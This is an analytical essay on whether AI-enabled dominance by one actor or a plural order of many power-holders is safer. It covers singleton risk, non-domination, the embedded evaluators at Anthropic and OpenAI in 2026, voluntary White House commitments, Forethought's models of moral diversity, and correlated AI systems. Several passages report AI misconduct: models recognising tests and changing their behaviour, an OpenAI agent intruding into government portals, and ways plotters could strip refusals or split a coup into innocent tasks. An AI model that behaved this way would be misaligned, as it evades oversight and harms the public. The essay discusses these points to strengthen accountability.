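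Putting everything in one basket does not by itself raise the average risk. If ten states each have a 10 per cent chance of turning bad, one bad state is expected, which is a tenth of the world. A singleton with a 10 per cent chance of turning bad puts the same share of the world at risk on average. The difference comes from how long the failure lasts. If a government turns bad at a yearly rate $a$ and recovers at a yearly rate $r$, the share of time it spends being bad in the long run is

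$$\frac{a}{a+r}$$

Suppose a well-governed state has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of turning bad ($a$), and neighbours help to keep a bad state's yearly chance of recovering ($r$) at 5 per cent. The state then spends about 9 per cent of the time under bad government. A singleton that turns bad just as often, but has only a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of recovering, spends 83 per cent of the time under bad government. To match the ordinary state, it would have to turn bad fifty times less often. These rates are invented, and neighbours can also make a state worse by threatening it. Still, designers of a singleton would have to prevent failures that other states now help to repair.

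Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could deliberately keep a variety of societies inside itself, so that people could compare them. This would help against stagnation or a bad economic policy in one region, but much less if the government at the top turned bad, because it could close the borders between regions or end the variety. He also mentions the burden of extra bureaucracy and the danger of trying to create a singleton by force while others can still fight back, though trying to prevent one can be dangerous too.

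### The moral objection

Apart from these practical worries, many people object to dominance even under a ruler who never abuses it. The philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination explains why. By this standard, a person is unfree if somebody else has the unchecked power to interfere with them, even if that power is never used, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. Similarly, if a dominant company gave every village a free clinic, the villagers would still depend on the company's willingness to keep providing it.

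Rost explains that, on Pettit's view, a state can coerce people without dominating them if they share control over it equally. A democratic world republic could in principle meet this condition, but a coalition of democracies could meet it at home and still dominate everyone else, however well it treated them. Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that freedom depends on how likely other people are to interfere, not on whether they could. If they are right, a ruler who would almost certainly never interfere takes away very little freedom, and the moral objection becomes a practical one about how anyone could be that certain.

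Knowing better than everyone else would not give a dominant actor the right to give orders. The philosopher David Estlund calls that inference the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know what a patient should eat, but has no right to force the patient to eat it. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, makes a similar point about companies. Meta, the owner of Facebook, set up a court-like Oversight Board to review its decisions about what people may post. Abiri argues that such procedures can make a company's decisions fairer without justifying its power to make them. Good rules would likewise not give an AI company the right to govern the world.

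In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that separate states, even hostile ones, were better than one power absorbing them all into a universal monarchy. He thought that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, and that a universal monarchy would become a soulless despotism, destroying the beginnings of good in people before collapsing into anarchy. He preferred a federation of free states. AI weakens his argument about territory, since a government with enough AI officials could enforce the same law everywhere, and this makes the despotism he feared more likely to last.

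How an actor becomes dominant also matters morally. Some people compare the first AGI project to the One Ring in J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its owner power over everyone and which several wise characters refuse to take. A project that gains such power takes away everyone else's say in the future, even if many of them later like the result. An actor that gains influence by persuading people of its values, or by selling them things they want, leaves them able to refuse. An international coalition would have a better claim to dominance than a company, but the citizens of its member countries would have to agree to the plan, and an intelligence explosion might leave no time to ask them.

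Power could corrupt a decent person. Most people behave fairly well partly because they live among others of similar power, whose help they need and whose anger they would rather avoid. These everyday pressures help neighbours get along without understanding each other's deepest values. A person with absolute power would escape them, so good behaviour beforehand is weak evidence of good behaviour afterwards. A ruler might also use safety as an excuse to crush opponents, sincerely describing this as preventing a catastrophe. Having a few powerful projects instead of one would preserve some of the pressure, unless they colluded.

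This objection doesn't prove that taking such power is always wrong. If the only alternative were a war that killed billions, many people would accept some illegitimacy to avoid it. But the good results would have to make up for the wrong of taking power illegitimately, and for the risk that they never came.

### Whether a good ruler could do better than quarrelling democracies

The best reply is that a benevolent and competent ruler could achieve things that democracies argue about for decades. Such a ruler would not have to win the next election, could plan for people not yet born, and could quickly stop an arms race. The political theorist Robert Dahl argued against rule by wise guardians partly because nobody had shown the knowledge and virtue the job requires. Rost notes that a superintelligent AI might appear to have the required knowledge.

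Some historical evidence supports the reply. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2005) studied countries whose leaders died in office from illness or accidents. Such deaths come at more or less random times, so a change in economic growth afterwards probably reflects the change of leader. Growth changed markedly after the deaths of autocrats but hardly at all after those of democratic leaders. An autocrat can therefore raise or lower growth considerably.

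On average, countries do not seem to grow faster under autocrats. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, in *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), estimate that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per person by about 20 per cent over 25 years. Autocracies also appear to overstate their growth. Luis Martínez (2022) compared official growth rates with satellite measurements of light at night and estimated that autocracies exaggerate their growth by about 35 per cent, so a reported rate of 5.4 per cent would mean a true rate of about 4 per cent. The economist William Easterly adds that people give autocrats too much credit for booms that owe a lot to luck.

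Some autocracies have done very well. In *Making Autocracy Work*, Besley and Kudamatsu (2007) found that leaders changed more often in successful autocracies than in unsuccessful ones. They argue that autocracy works best when a group around the leader, such as a ruling party, can remove a bad leader without losing its own position. The best-run autocracies thus relied on a kind of accountability. A ruler with obedient AI could escape it by governing without the party.

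This research covers economic growth in countries that had neighbours to trade with and learn from. We cannot infer from it how an unchallenged world ruler would behave, but most of the things such a ruler would lack are ones that made autocrats perform better.

The reply also needs a reliable way to choose the ruler. Suppose a good ruler's world is worth 90, a bad ruler's is worth 10 and a plural order is worth 60. If $g$ is the chance of getting a good ruler, dominance is better when

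$$90g+10(1-g)>60$$

which requires $g$ to be above 62.5 per cent. A first ruler might clear that bar. But if each ruler has an 80 per cent chance of being good, the chance that the first five are all good is only 33 per cent, and a bad one might never leave. A ruler who lived forever would avoid the problem of succession, but nobody could then replace a ruler who changed.

People would also struggle to tell whether they had chosen well. The philosopher Joseph Raz argues that an authority can be legitimate if people do better by following it than by relying on their own judgement, even if they cannot follow its reasoning. In that case, they would have to judge it by its record. Rost points out that a far more capable ruler could shape the figures people used to judge it. Under a single world government, there would also be no other country to compare it with, whereas economists can judge a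 central bank by comparing inflation in dozens of countries.

### Checks inside the dominant actor

If nobody outside could correct a dominant actor, its own parts might correct one another. Rome tried this in emergencies, when the Senate could appoint a dictator with full authority for up to six months, on condition that he preserved the existing constitution. In 458 BC, Cincinnatus took the office, resolved a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned. Rost attributes such restraint to social expectations and the prospect of punishment. Both weakened over time, and in 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life.

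The Roman example suggests that a separation of powers needs more than separate offices. A court can restrain a president if somebody will carry out its rulings against the president's wishes. If the court's clerks, the police and the army all used AI that the president controlled, the president could ignore those rulings. For real separation, the court would need its own AI and money, and some officers who obeyed it. A dominant actor divided in this way would start to resemble a plural order, and its safety would come from the independent powers inside it.

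AI systems could also refuse unlawful orders. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells Claude never to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. A power grab needs people who can refuse to take part, and Anthropic reasons that AI systems that replace those people should be willing to refuse too. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether somebody gained it by a fair process, whether others can still check it and whether the person is acting openly. Anthropic wants Claude to support checks and balances even when the law doesn't require them, which matters because a would-be dictator may change the law first.

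Obedient AI would remove a surprisingly strong protection. Suppose a coup needs 1,000 officials, and each has only a 1 per cent chance of refusing and exposing it. The chance that all of them cooperate is

$$0.99^{1000}\approx0.00004$$

or about 1 in 23,000. If 1,000 copies of one AI system do the same jobs, they will probably all make the same decision. A system with a 1 per cent chance of refusing would let the coup go ahead 99 per cent of the time. A system with a 99 per cent chance of refusing would stop it almost as reliably as the officials. Well-trained AI could therefore be a good check, but everything would depend on the training of one system.

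A company plotting a coup could retrain a model that had been taught to refuse to help, or build a special version without that restriction. Anthropic's published constitution covers its general-access models, so it does not settle how a special-purpose model would behave. The plotters could also divide the coup into small tasks that each looked innocent, or find one false story that persuaded every copy of the model. Someone outside the company would have to check which models it was using and what it had trained them to do.

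### The evaluators of autumn 2026

Outsiders began to do some of that checking in the autumn of 2026. In September, Amodei proposed that AI companies give teams of evaluators employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work. The company said it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, because some of it could help criminals or competitors. It shows that sensitive information to evaluators, who publish their conclusions.

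METR has six people at Anthropic, which supplied them with equipment and workspace, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to remove some sensitive details.

Although Anthropic heavily redacted the November report on its research speed-up, METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that the company had removed evidence, and tell readers when a finding depended heavily on that evidence. Outsiders learned more than the company would probably have told them, but they had to trust METR's reading of evidence they could not see.

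Some critics doubt that METR deserves this trust. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the group is too small and too close to the company. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. The more serious complaint is that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. A bank supervisor who finds a dangerous practice has the backing of a regulator, but METR can only write about what it finds.

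OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. The company named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. The team will look at whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect it in the models' reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

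Sam Altman had promised evaluators employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the pilot gave them much more restricted access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the company had not kept its promise. Apollo Research did secure the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under, which is useful because it helps readers distinguish a clean result from an area that nobody examined.

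Even full access may not reveal what a model would do. Rost cites evidence that leading models can recognise tests with up to 80 per cent accuracy and change their behaviour. Testing can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot rule one out. Nuclear inspectors have an easier job, because centrifuges do not behave differently under inspection.

### The White House commitments

On 29 September, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI made a "morally binding" pledge, formally called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. They promised to control and monitor their models, hire independent auditors and set up board committees to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor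 model safety’*, reports that in December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to hold a board review by then, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

| Arrangement | Information | Reasons | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six evaluators see far more than the public, who get a redacted report | METR can question staff and publish its disagreements | METR can impose none |
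| OpenAI's assessors | Each team sees an agreed part of the company's work for a limited time | The teams can question the company's methods and publish findings | The teams can impose none |
| White House commitments | Auditors report to a committee of each company's own board | The committee can question managers | The signatories announced no penalties |

Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce the commitments. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump expected the companies to police one another because their businesses would suffer if something went wrong. Rivals have a reason to expose each other's failures, but they may also share an interest in keeping regulators away.

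Recent incidents suggest that self-reporting is a poor substitute for outside inspection. Görgen reports that OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into Australia's Medicare portal, but told the Australian government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox. Researchers at Transluce, not OpenAI, discovered the intrusions into American government websites. Government oversight can also leave the public uninformed. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported in August that the administration would share its plan for vetting new models only with selected companies.

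Supporters see the agreement as a start. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that leaves questions open. The agreement acknowledges that governments might later turn its promises into law. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told reporters that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

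A law could give evaluators access that companies could not withdraw and let a regulator stop a company from using a dangerous model. But the regulator may not use its powers in time. Federal Reserve supervisors found serious problems at Silicon Valley Bank before it failed in 2023, but did not force the bank to fix them soon enough. Even so, a regulator that acts too slowly can learn to act faster, as long as it can still make the company obey.

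For now, METR's reports can matter without legal force because customers can switch to another company, investors can sell their shares and legislators can pass new laws. If Anthropic became dominant, METR could publish the same findings, but customers, investors and legislators would be unable to act on them.

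## How many independent holders of power would be best

The best number of power-holders, meaning people with a real say over the world's resources, could in principle be anything from one to eight billion. Customers, investors and legislators can restrain a company because they each have some power. More power-holders would mean more checks of this kind, but also more people who could start a war, block an agreement or extort everyone else.

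### What the usual arguments for pluralism support

Moral uncertainty is a common reason for spreading power, but it supports doing so only under further conditions. Nobody knows for sure which moral view is right, so it seems rash to let the followers of one view decide everything. Yet if ten groups hold different moral views and one is right, giving all the world's resources to a group chosen at random has a 10 per cent chance of putting everything to the best use. Giving each group a tenth is certain to put a tenth to the best use, which is the same on average. Dividing the resources could do better if, for example, the right group can achieve half of its aims with a tenth of the resources, or if the groups learn from one another or strike bargains.

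In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill defended "experiments in living" because people can discover which ways of life are good only if somebody tries them. *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026) describes a recent version of this argument by the philosophers Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen. They argue that most people who explore unusual moral ideas will be mistaken, but a few, like the first opponents of slavery, will have found something that everyone else missed. In *Moral Diversity and the Division of Moral Labor*, Nguyen and Bailey (2025) add that different temperaments suit different moral work. A fierce campaigner for justice may be no good at comforting the bereaved, and a community needs people who can do each.

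These arguments support freedom more directly than they support separate centres of power. A tolerant world government could leave communes, monasteries and campaigners alone, as liberal democracies do now. Independent powers would provide insurance, because people whose experiment offended one government could try it under another.

Variety also helps when things fail for different reasons. If ten cities run their power grids with the same AI system, and a fault has a 5 per cent chance of shutting that system down this year, all ten have a 5 per cent chance of losing power together. With ten unrelated systems, each equally likely to fail, that chance is about one in ten trillion. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) borrow the term "requisite variety" from cybernetics, the study of control, for enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. A thermostat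 that can only turn on the heating lacks the variety to cope with a heatwave. But they also think the parts of a system need sufficiently compatible goals, so this is an argument for different tools and methods, which a single government could buy.

The case for respecting disagreement doesn't depend on good results. Tech Policy Press' *AI safety requires pluralism not a single moral operating system* cites Isaiah Berlin's view that genuine goods, such as justice and mercy, can conflict in ways that reasoning can't resolve, so enforcing one moral framework leads to coercion. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* takes up John Rawls's question of how free and equal citizens could share a stable society while disagreeing deeply about religion and morality. These ideas support room for different convictions and an equal say in common decisions. A democratic world republic could offer both, for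 as long as it stayed democratic. *The Advantages of Moral Diversity* warns that unchecked diversity can end in chaos and conflict, and recommends general principles that people can share but interpret differently.

### A model with four types of people

None of these arguments gives a number. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* tries to calculate how many power-holders would be best for reaching a nearly ideal future. The calculation leaves out fairness and how people gain power. It assumes that power-holders differ from one another about as much as two randomly selected people do today, and sorts them into four types.

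| Type | What they want |
|---|---|
| Devoted people | To fill as much of the universe as possible with many kinds of flourishing beings |
| Rivals | The same resources for something else, such as untouched space or copies of themselves |
| Easygoing people | A pleasant civilisation in the Milky Way, with little interest in anything further away |
| Destroyers | Something that ruins the future for everybody else |

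Forethought calls the first type "bodhisattvas", after the Buddhist figures who dedicate themselves to helping others. This type pursues what the author guesses are the right values, and readers who disagree can substitute their own.

We can leave out the destroyers for now and imagine an auction of space after an intelligence explosion. Easygoing people bid up the price of the Milky Way and nearby galaxies. The distant galaxies, which are nearly all of the space for sale, stay cheap, and the devoted people and rivals divide them. If there are $B$ devoted people and $R$ rivals, all equally wealthy, the future achieves a fraction $B/(B+R)$ of its possible value. If nobody is devoted, it achieves roughly nothing by this measure, even if life in the Milky Way is pleasant.

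With $N$ power-holders, of whom a fraction $p$ are devoted and a fraction $q$ are rivals on average, the expected value is

$$E=\frac{p}{p+q}\left[1-(1-p-q)^N\right]$$

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one person wants the distant galaxies. The table uses Forethought's example of one devoted person and one rival in every 10,000. Its last column adds one destroyer per 100,000 people, and any destroyer would reduce the value to zero.

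| Power-holders | Expected value without destroyers | Expected value with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.00002 |

A single ruler would almost certainly be easygoing and leave the distant galaxies unused. Each additional power-holder would make it more likely that at least one is devoted. A group of 100,000 would almost certainly include several devoted people and several rivals, so adding more would make an even split more reliable without improving the average.

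The one-in-10,000 figure is only an illustration. To estimate the true rate, Forethought multiplies three guesses. Between 0.1 and 50 per cent of people might be committed enough to spend most of their resources on doing good. Of those, 10 to 50 per cent might reflect on their values in the right way, and 1 to 100 per cent of the remainder might start from the right intuitions. The product is between one in a million and one in four. If one person in four were devoted and another one in four a rival, ten power-holders would be plenty. If each type were one in a million, even a million power-holders would achieve a value of only 0.43. Averaged over this range, each tenfold increase in the number of power-holders adds about the same amount of value, until the gains stop between 100,000 and a million.

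The result also requires rivals to be about as rare as devoted people. But a rough guess in *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025, partly written with Fin Moorhouse) implies that about a tenth of people would want ever more resources for one purpose or another. If one in 10,000 people were devoted and one in ten were a rival, the devoted would get only about a thousandth of the distant galaxies. The expected value could then never exceed 0.001, and adding power-holders beyond the first few dozen would gain almost nothing. Forethought accepts that a few devoted people achieve little when rivals are this common.

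Counting power-holders also gives a different result from counting states. In the example without destroyers, a world of 195 independent autocracies, each with one ruler, would have an expected value of about 0.02, compared with 0.50 for a single dominant democracy whose million citizens each controlled an equal share of resources. The citizens would need separate shares because, if they decided everything by majority vote, the hundred or so devoted people among them would always be outvoted.

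### Destructive minorities

Forethought can think of two ways a single power-holder could ruin the future. It could start a race through space that wastes most of the resources there, or trigger a physical catastrophe such as false vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which empty space collapses into a different state and destroys everything the collapse reaches. A power-holder might start the race because it values rapid expansion for its own sake, or might threaten a catastrophe to extort concessions and then have to carry out the threat.

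If destroyers make up a fraction $d$ of the population, the best number of power-holders is approximately

$$N^*=\frac{1}{p+q}\ln\left(1+\frac{p+q}{d}\right)$$

With the rates in the table, the best number of power-holders is about 15,000. If destroyers were ten times as common, it would fall only to about 5,500, and if they were ten times rarer, it would rise only to about 27,000. Forethought's own guess at the rate is very wide, from one destroyer in 10,000 people to one in 100 million, and suggests that extra power-holders help until there are about 10,000 and do harm after that.

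This assumes that one destroyer could succeed alone, which Forethought considers rather unlikely. Other power-holders could foresee the danger and refuse to let anyone leave the solar system without a verifiable promise. Such a rule may be worth more than limiting the number of power-holders. With 100,000 power-holders, stopping nine out of ten destroyers would raise the expected value from 0.18 to 0.45.

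### Goods that everyone values a little

Even if nearly all power-holders are rivals, a large number of them could still do well by contributing to something they all value slightly. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each would most like to fill their galaxy with simulations of themselves. They also value civilisations of happy people, wherever those are, but only a thousandth as much.

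Left alone, everyone makes copies of themselves. If they all agree to create happy civilisations instead, each person gets a million galaxies of something worth a thousandth as much, which is a thousand times better by that person's own values. With only 500 people, the same agreement would leave each of them half as well off, so nobody would sign it. In general, if people value the shared good $m$ times as much as their private one, an agreement can benefit them only when

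$$N\geq\frac{1}{m}$$

Forethought guesses that $m$ is between one in a million and one, so this benefit also grows until there are about a million power-holders.

But each person would do better still by letting the others pay for the shared good and continuing to make copies. Advanced AI could make contracts cheaper and more reliable without removing this temptation, and people might even edit their own minds so that they no longer valued the shared good. Governments have usually solved the problem with taxes, so this benefit of moral diversity is easier to get inside one political order than among many. Forethought therefore favours spreading power among many people while avoiding a world of millions of independent territories that nobody can tax.

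The case weakens if people's preferences differ from those assumed. Some people may give a fixed share of their income to good causes regardless of how much good each pound does, so an agreement that made their giving more effective would not lead them to give more. Under some assumptions, spreading wealth more widely even reduces spending on shared goods. The shared goals might also be worthless or cruel. Finally, the number of power holders on Earth could matter less under an unusual theory of choice. A dictator who believed that countless similar minds elsewhere in the universe were making the same decision might treat choosing to fund the shared good as evidence that those minds would fund it too, which would be a reason to fund it even without partners.

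### Reflection among equals

Equals can argue freely with one another, whereas people who depend on a ruler's favour may not dare to disagree with the ruler. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from going from one power-holder to somewhere between ten and a hundred, provided they spend time with one another and not just with friends and flattering AI systems.

The more people hold power, the more likely it is that some of them will advocate rare moral views. For example, if most people cared only about conscious experience, but something entirely different also mattered, one power-holder who already believed this could have AI systems develop the idea and present it to the others. People without power could make the same case, but they might lack the AI to develop it, or be afraid to argue with the people they depended on.

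A moral view doesn't need its own advocate among those in power if at least one of them decides to investigate every view. Forethought imagines "superreflectors", who would ask their AI systems to build the best version of every known moral outlook and invent millions more. If between one person in ten and one in 10,000 would do this, a group of 10,000 would probably include at least one, and enlarging the group further would add little.

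### A range from 10,000 to a million

In Forethought's model, the best number of power-holders is between $10^4$ and $10^6$. This range depends heavily on guessed rates. The author's overall guess is higher, because the model ignores the unfairness of concentrated power and the kind of people who tend to win it.

Real power-holders would also be more alike than strangers are. People who seize power together usually know one another and often share a background, like the staff of one AI company or the officials of one administration. If a thousand conspirators were only as varied as 20 random people, their expected value in the first model would be about 0.002 instead of 0.09. Forethought thinks this problem is less serious if power ends up with a broad class of capital owners.

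The range is therefore most useful for comparing dangers. In the model, going from a million power-holders to ten would lose nearly all the benefits, while going from a billion to a million would lose very few. Forethought concludes that, on this view, preventing coups by small groups matters more than preventing a gradual rise in wealth inequality. Someone who cared about fairness might disagree, since the drop from a billion to a million would leave nearly a billion people without a say.

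### Moral trade

The auction in the model is a form of moral trade, the philosopher Toby Ord's term for a bargain between people with different values that leaves each better off by their own values. If Annie cares about recycling and Bob hates litter, Annie can stop dropping litter in return for Bob's recycling, and both will think the world has improved. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, the essay on bargaining in MacAskill's collection, gives a larger example. People with ordinary tastes could turn the Milky Way into a comfortable utopia while a small group who wanted as much happiness as possible took all the other galaxies, and each side would get nearly everything it cared about.

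People can also combine their aims. If one group values happiness and another values wisdom, they could create a society of people who are both very happy and very wise. AI could make such bargains easier by finding deals nobody had thought of and writing unbreakable contracts.

Bargaining works worst between people who want unlimited amounts of different things. Two believers who agree that only worship matters may still have no deal to make if they worship different gods, because each sees a temple to the other's god as wasted space. Either could more easily reach a deal with an environmentalist. If two people with such unlimited wants each own a galaxy, even a perfect compromise could at most double the value each gets, by giving each the full value of two galaxies instead of one.

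Politics can also prevent a trade. Under majority rule, most people might ban something they cared little about but a minority prized. If only a few people held power, some views would have nobody to bargain for them. The timing of a trade matters too. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people who are still fairly poor might settle for comfort and safety and leave distant space to others. Once they had all the comfort they could use, they might want the galaxies as well and demand much more in return for giving them up.

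### The problem of threats

Trade can also turn into extortion. If Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice does not, Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob pays her. The world is then worse by Bob's values than if they had never met, because either he pays and she spends the money on things he considers worthless, or he refuses and the animals suffer.

A few threats that people actually carried out could cancel out a great deal of good. If they use up a fraction $t$ of all resources, and each unit of harm counts $w$ times as much as a unit of good, the value of the future is

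$$V=(1-t)-wt$$

When $t$ is 1 per cent, the future is worth 0.98 if harm and good count equally, 0.89 if harm counts ten times as much as good, and less than zero if harm counts a hundred times as much.

Threats could do damage even if nobody carried them out. People with good values may be less willing to make them, and could lose most of their resources to people who will. Courts punish blackmail today, but it is hard to distinguish from legitimate requests. For example, Bob is allowed to ask Alice for money by truthfully telling her that he will be miserable without it, even if his misery would upset her. MacAskill and Moorhouse are not sure that any law against destructive threats would both last and be acceptable to everyone. They say they have not studied the subject closely, and little public research exists, partly because writing about threats may encourage people to make them.

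The risk of threats weakens the case for having many power-holders more than the risk that one of them would destroy the world, because people can make threats without wanting destruction or being able to end the world. A sole ruler would have no equals to extort but could still threaten everybody else. The prospects for moral trade therefore look best when many people hold power under a common law that they cannot escape by making threats, and worst when many independent powers answer to no higher authority.

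### Many AI systems or one

A similar dispute concerns AI itself. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) argues for spreading capable AI as widely as possible. Naam, a computer scientist and novelist born under a dictatorship in Egypt, considers concentrated power the greatest risk. Sam Altman has also argued against building a single superintelligence (Parekh, 2026, *AI: OpenAI's 'Trillion AIs' Future*), although his company would earn money from selling AI to everybody.

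Part of Naam's case is that keeping the best models for a few organisations would leave everyone else's websites, hospitals and power stations exposed to attackers. He also argues that competition between several companies would make a monopoly less likely, and that models anyone can download would make it less likely still. He wants developers to use one another's AI systems to check their own. He accepts that people will misuse open models, as they have misused every earlier technology, but thinks the controls needed to stop them could lead to totalitarian rule.

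Naam would change his mind if he believed that an AI model could by itself pose a real risk of extinction. Even at the lowest rate in Forethought's model, one destroyer in 100 million people, a world of eight billion would contain about 80. If each of them owned an AI system that could end civilisation, the defenders would have to stop all 80. Naam's comparison with earlier technologies would be much stronger if the worst that one person's AI could do were a serious crime.

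Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, is torn between two dangers. He argues that people whose rights depend on whoever controls superintelligence would keep them only by permission, but he warns that spreading it makes catastrophes from competition more likely. He would rather pause the development of leading AI systems altogether. Without a pause, he thinks a gradual process might spread AI while keeping power balanced. He also distinguishes giving everyone their own AI from putting a democratic government in charge of it. Government control could give millions of people a share in decisions without giving each of them a weapon, though they would then have to keep control of the government.

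### Whether competition makes every actor seek power

Some critics of a world with many AI systems think it would not stay plural. In SayIt's *2025 10 20 conversation with plex* (2025), the AI safety researcher plex and Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, discuss Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which superintelligent Minds run giant spaceships and look after the people on board. plex argues that if the Minds were competing for power, those that devoted fewer resources to their passengers would gradually outgrow the rest. Requiring every ship to carry 100,000 conscious people, plex says, would only lead each Mind to find the way of carrying them that used the fewest resources.

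On plex's reading, the Culture stays kind because its Minds share certain values and would unite against any Mind that did something repulsive. That would make the Culture a sort of singleton, even though it has many members. In the talk *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith (2025) asks more generally whether good values are at an inherent disadvantage against "locust-like" ones.

Tang agreed that communities that looked after their members could lose to a ruthless outsider if nobody could punish it. Tang proposed starting with local AI systems that each serve one community and pursue no wider goals, and making it unacceptable to build any other kind. Tang cited as a precedent the Montreal Protocol, which phased out gases that damage the ozone layer. The treaty set a deadline before replacements were commercially ready, and companies then developed them. plex replied that nobody has ever held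 back a technology as valuable as AI, that systems with fewer limits would earn more, and that a developer could hide how far it had loosened those limits more easily than others could find out.

The strength of plex's argument depends on what happens to the actors that fall behind. If defending territory is much easier than attacking it, a community that spends half its income on its people will own a shrinking share of the universe but can keep living as it likes. If the fastest-growing actor can eventually take what the others have, all of them must either keep up or unite to stop it. They could unite without merging, but they would need to detect a power grab early and respond while they were still collectively stronger than the actor attempting it, which is harder if growth is very fast.

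### Many users, few models

A world with thousands of independent companies and governments could still have little variety if they all relied on the same few AI systems. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, MacAskill discussed how the character of these systems could become "the personality of most of the world's workforce". In September 2025, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described to Luisa Rodriguez a future with only a handful of superintelligent systems, which would in effect control the robot armies and what people read. He therefore wants a democratic process to decide the systems' values.

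A standard formula from statistics shows how quickly similarity cancels out numbers. If $n$ advisers make errors with a correlation of $\rho$, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical, averaging their advice is only as good as averaging

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent advisers. A thousand AI advisers with a correlation of 0.01 are worth about 91 independent ones. At 0.1 they are worth ten, and at 0.5 they are worth two, as a million of them would be.

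The correlation is higher because developers use broadly similar training methods and followers often train their models on the leaders' answers. This copying helps prevent a monopoly, but it also passes on the leaders' tendencies and blind spots. Close competition between five companies may therefore do a lot to keep prices down while providing very little independent judgment.

The same problem could affect people's values. If a million voters asked one of three models what to think about the rights of digital minds, they might end up with only a few distinct opinions. AI could also have the opposite effect, since a model that built the best case for each user's unusual beliefs would preserve rare views. The outcome depends on how developers train their models and on whether users want to be given arguments or told what to think.

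Naam's proposal that AI systems check one another is especially sensitive to shared blind spots. If three systems each miss 10 per cent of dangerous faults independently, only one fault in a thousand gets past all three. If half of the faults that each one misses are missed by all three, about one in 20 gets through. A government would get more protection by paying for one checker with different training data and methods, even if it was slightly less accurate.

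## What to choose before transformative AI arrives

Governments and laboratories must choose their policies before they know whether anyone will dominate, or who it would be. A small example shows how the separate judgements combine. Suppose a dominant actor has a 50 per cent chance of being good, which makes its world worth 1, and otherwise its world is worth nothing. A plural order has a 10 per cent chance of ruin, perhaps through war or unsafe AI, and is worth 0.6 if it survives. The values of the dominated world and the plural order are

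$$D=g,\qquad P=(1-r)\,v$$

where $g$ is the chance of a good ruler, $r$ is the chance of ruin and $v$ is the value of a plural order that survives.

| Case | Chance of ruin | Value if it survives | Plural order | Dominant actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guess | 10% | 0.6 | **0.54** | 0.50 |
| Rivalry is more dangerous | 20% | 0.6 | 0.48 | **0.50** |
| Rivalry is more dangerous, but waiting improves the plural order | 20% | 0.7 | **0.56** | 0.50 |

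If $v$ is 0.6, the conclusion changes when the chance of ruin exceeds about 17 per cent, and nobody can estimate that chance to within a few percentage points.

The chance of ruin depends on whether rivals can stop arms races without a single authority above them. The value of a surviving plural order depends on how well its members trade and resist threats, and the chance of a good ruler depends on who tends to gain dominance. A bad ruler is valued at zero here on the assumption that tyranny lasts. If bad regimes usually ended, so that their worlds were worth 0.3 on average over the long run, dominance would be worth 0.65 and would be the better choice in all three cases.

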